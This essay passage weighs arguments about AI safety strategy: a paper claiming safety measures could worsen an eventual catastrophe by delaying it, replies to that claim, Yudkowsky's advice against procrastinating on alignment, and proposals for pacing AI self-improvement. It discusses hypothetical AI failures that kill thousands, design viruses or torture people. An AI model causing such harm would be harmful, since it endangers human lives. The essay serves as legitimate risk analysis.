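In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that work meant to make AI safer could increase the harm AI does. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse it and let her fall now, when she would break only a few bones.

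Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. The paper counts as a failure an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure, because they postpone it.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

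People therefore shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure in the first year does 1 unit of harm, and each year of delay makes it 50% worse. If *q* is the chance of a failure in any year that begins without one, the expected harm from the first failure is:

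*q* + 1.5*q*(1 − *q*) + 1.5²*q*(1 − *q*)² + …

with one term for each year that the danger lasts. A safety measure lowers *q*. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected harm if the danger ends after three years | Expected harm if it never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.16 | 2 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.42 | Grows without limit |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain in every row, and better safety makes the disaster worse. Better safety reduces the expected harm if the danger ends after three years, when there may be no failure at all. Safety measures are therefore most useful to people who expect something to end the danger, such as a solution to alignment or a lasting halt.

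The harm also can't grow forever, though the last column assumes it can. Once AI could kill everyone, postponing the failure gives people more years to live and barely makes the disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only before AI reaches the level of capability at which a failure might be fatal. They add that there may be no maximum, since an AI could torture people instead of killing them.

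The paper considers three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The paper responds that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets ever harder to reach, like hitting the exact centre of a dartboard, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. It argues that using AI to improve safety wouldn't solve this, because even if AI's power to protect matched its power to harm on average, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

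People who favour mitigation would limit the damage instead, like someone putting cushions under the climber. The paper says this faces the same obstacles, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. But it concedes that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and let her slow her fall, so they could be worth providing.

The third group, whom the paper calls holists, look beyond the first failure. They argue that a failure might teach people how to prevent the next one, or that AI's benefits might outweigh the eventual disaster. The paper replies that lessons may spread too slowly, and that nobody can be confident the benefits will outweigh the harm. It is more sympathetic to the argument that if disaster is coming anyway, people should at least prevent smaller tragedies on the way. But it warns that preventing them could make AI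 seem safe, which could attract more money and bring the disaster sooner.

The reply about learning is stronger than the paper allows, because the paper counts only failures that kill 10,000 people and leaves out smaller failures that people can learn from. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but OpenAI tightened its precautions afterwards. Safety work that makes such incidents visible could help people prevent a first large failure.

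There is still reason to worry that careful work can speed up AI. Amodei says Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices more when it leads, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A researcher who turns down a job on Anthropic's safety team for this reason may look as passive as a student in the naive groups. But he has judged what would help, and hasn't taken other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

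### What to do when nobody knows what to do

In 2017 Yudkowsky addressed people who said it was too early for useful work on alignment. He pointed to three papers, one co-written by Amodei, that described problems researchers could already study. He told anyone who thought those papers worthless to spend two hours by the clock sincerely looking for something better, and not to sabotage the search because they would rather work on something else.

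He also asked for a plan. In Russell's comparison with aliens, people who had good reason to wait could produce a schedule of what to do and when to start. Someone without a schedule is probably procrastinating. A person who sincerely believes that nothing can be done should find that alarming rather than reassuring.

He suggested that those who still meant to start later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best alignment scheme they could, and publish it even if it wasn't good enough. They would be embarrassed to publish something that showed no effort, so embarrassment would for once push them towards working on the problem.

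His answer is right about research into what to do. Suppose one of two policies would do 100 units of good and the other 100 units of harm, and nobody knows which is which. Picking one at random is worth nothing on average, the same as doing nothing. If a study can identify the right policy 70% of the time, following its advice is worth 40 units on average, so the study is worthwhile if it uses resources worth less than that. A person who can't tell which policy is better is therefore excused from choosing one today, but has a reason to fund the study.

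A study doesn't help if it finishes after the danger arrives, and one that makes AI more powerful could do more harm than good. Two hours of thought avoids both problems but may not produce much. Yudkowsky's advice also doesn't settle whether to support a slowdown or a halt, because a person can work hard on the question and remain unsure.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, apply similar reasoning to governments. They are unsure whether AI that automates its own development will prove as risky as many researchers fear. They recommend steps that would do little harm if the fears are exaggerated but would make it possible to slow down if they are not. The July letter from AI company employees similarly asked for an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

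### Seeing the danger without knowing how to help

According to a Macmillan textbook exercise, Darley and Latané suggested that people in larger groups are less likely to notice an event, interpret it as an emergency and take responsibility. A bystander who does all three still has to know how to help.

The smoke study is mainly evidence about whether people interpret what they see as an emergency. It can't show what people do when they recognise an emergency but don't know how to respond, because everyone in the room knew how to report smoke.

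The economics writer Noah Smith is at that later stage. In his blog introduction to Fist and Khan's article, he says there is a substantial chance that AI will design viruses that kill most people within the next decade or two. He also says that nobody really knows which precautions would be enough, and that he hasn't yet taken part in the debate about slowing down. He states his fear openly, and other people's calm hasn't reassured him.

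In Yudkowsky's test for embarrassment, readers imagine that everyone agrees on the odds and the policy. The test can't identify people like Smith, because acting would feel easier to them once the test had supplied the right policy.

A better question is what a person would do if they were certain of the danger and nobody would think less of them for acting. Someone who quickly names an action is probably holding back because of doubt, embarrassment or what they would have to give up. If they can't name one, an alarm would do little for them, because they still wouldn't know what to do.
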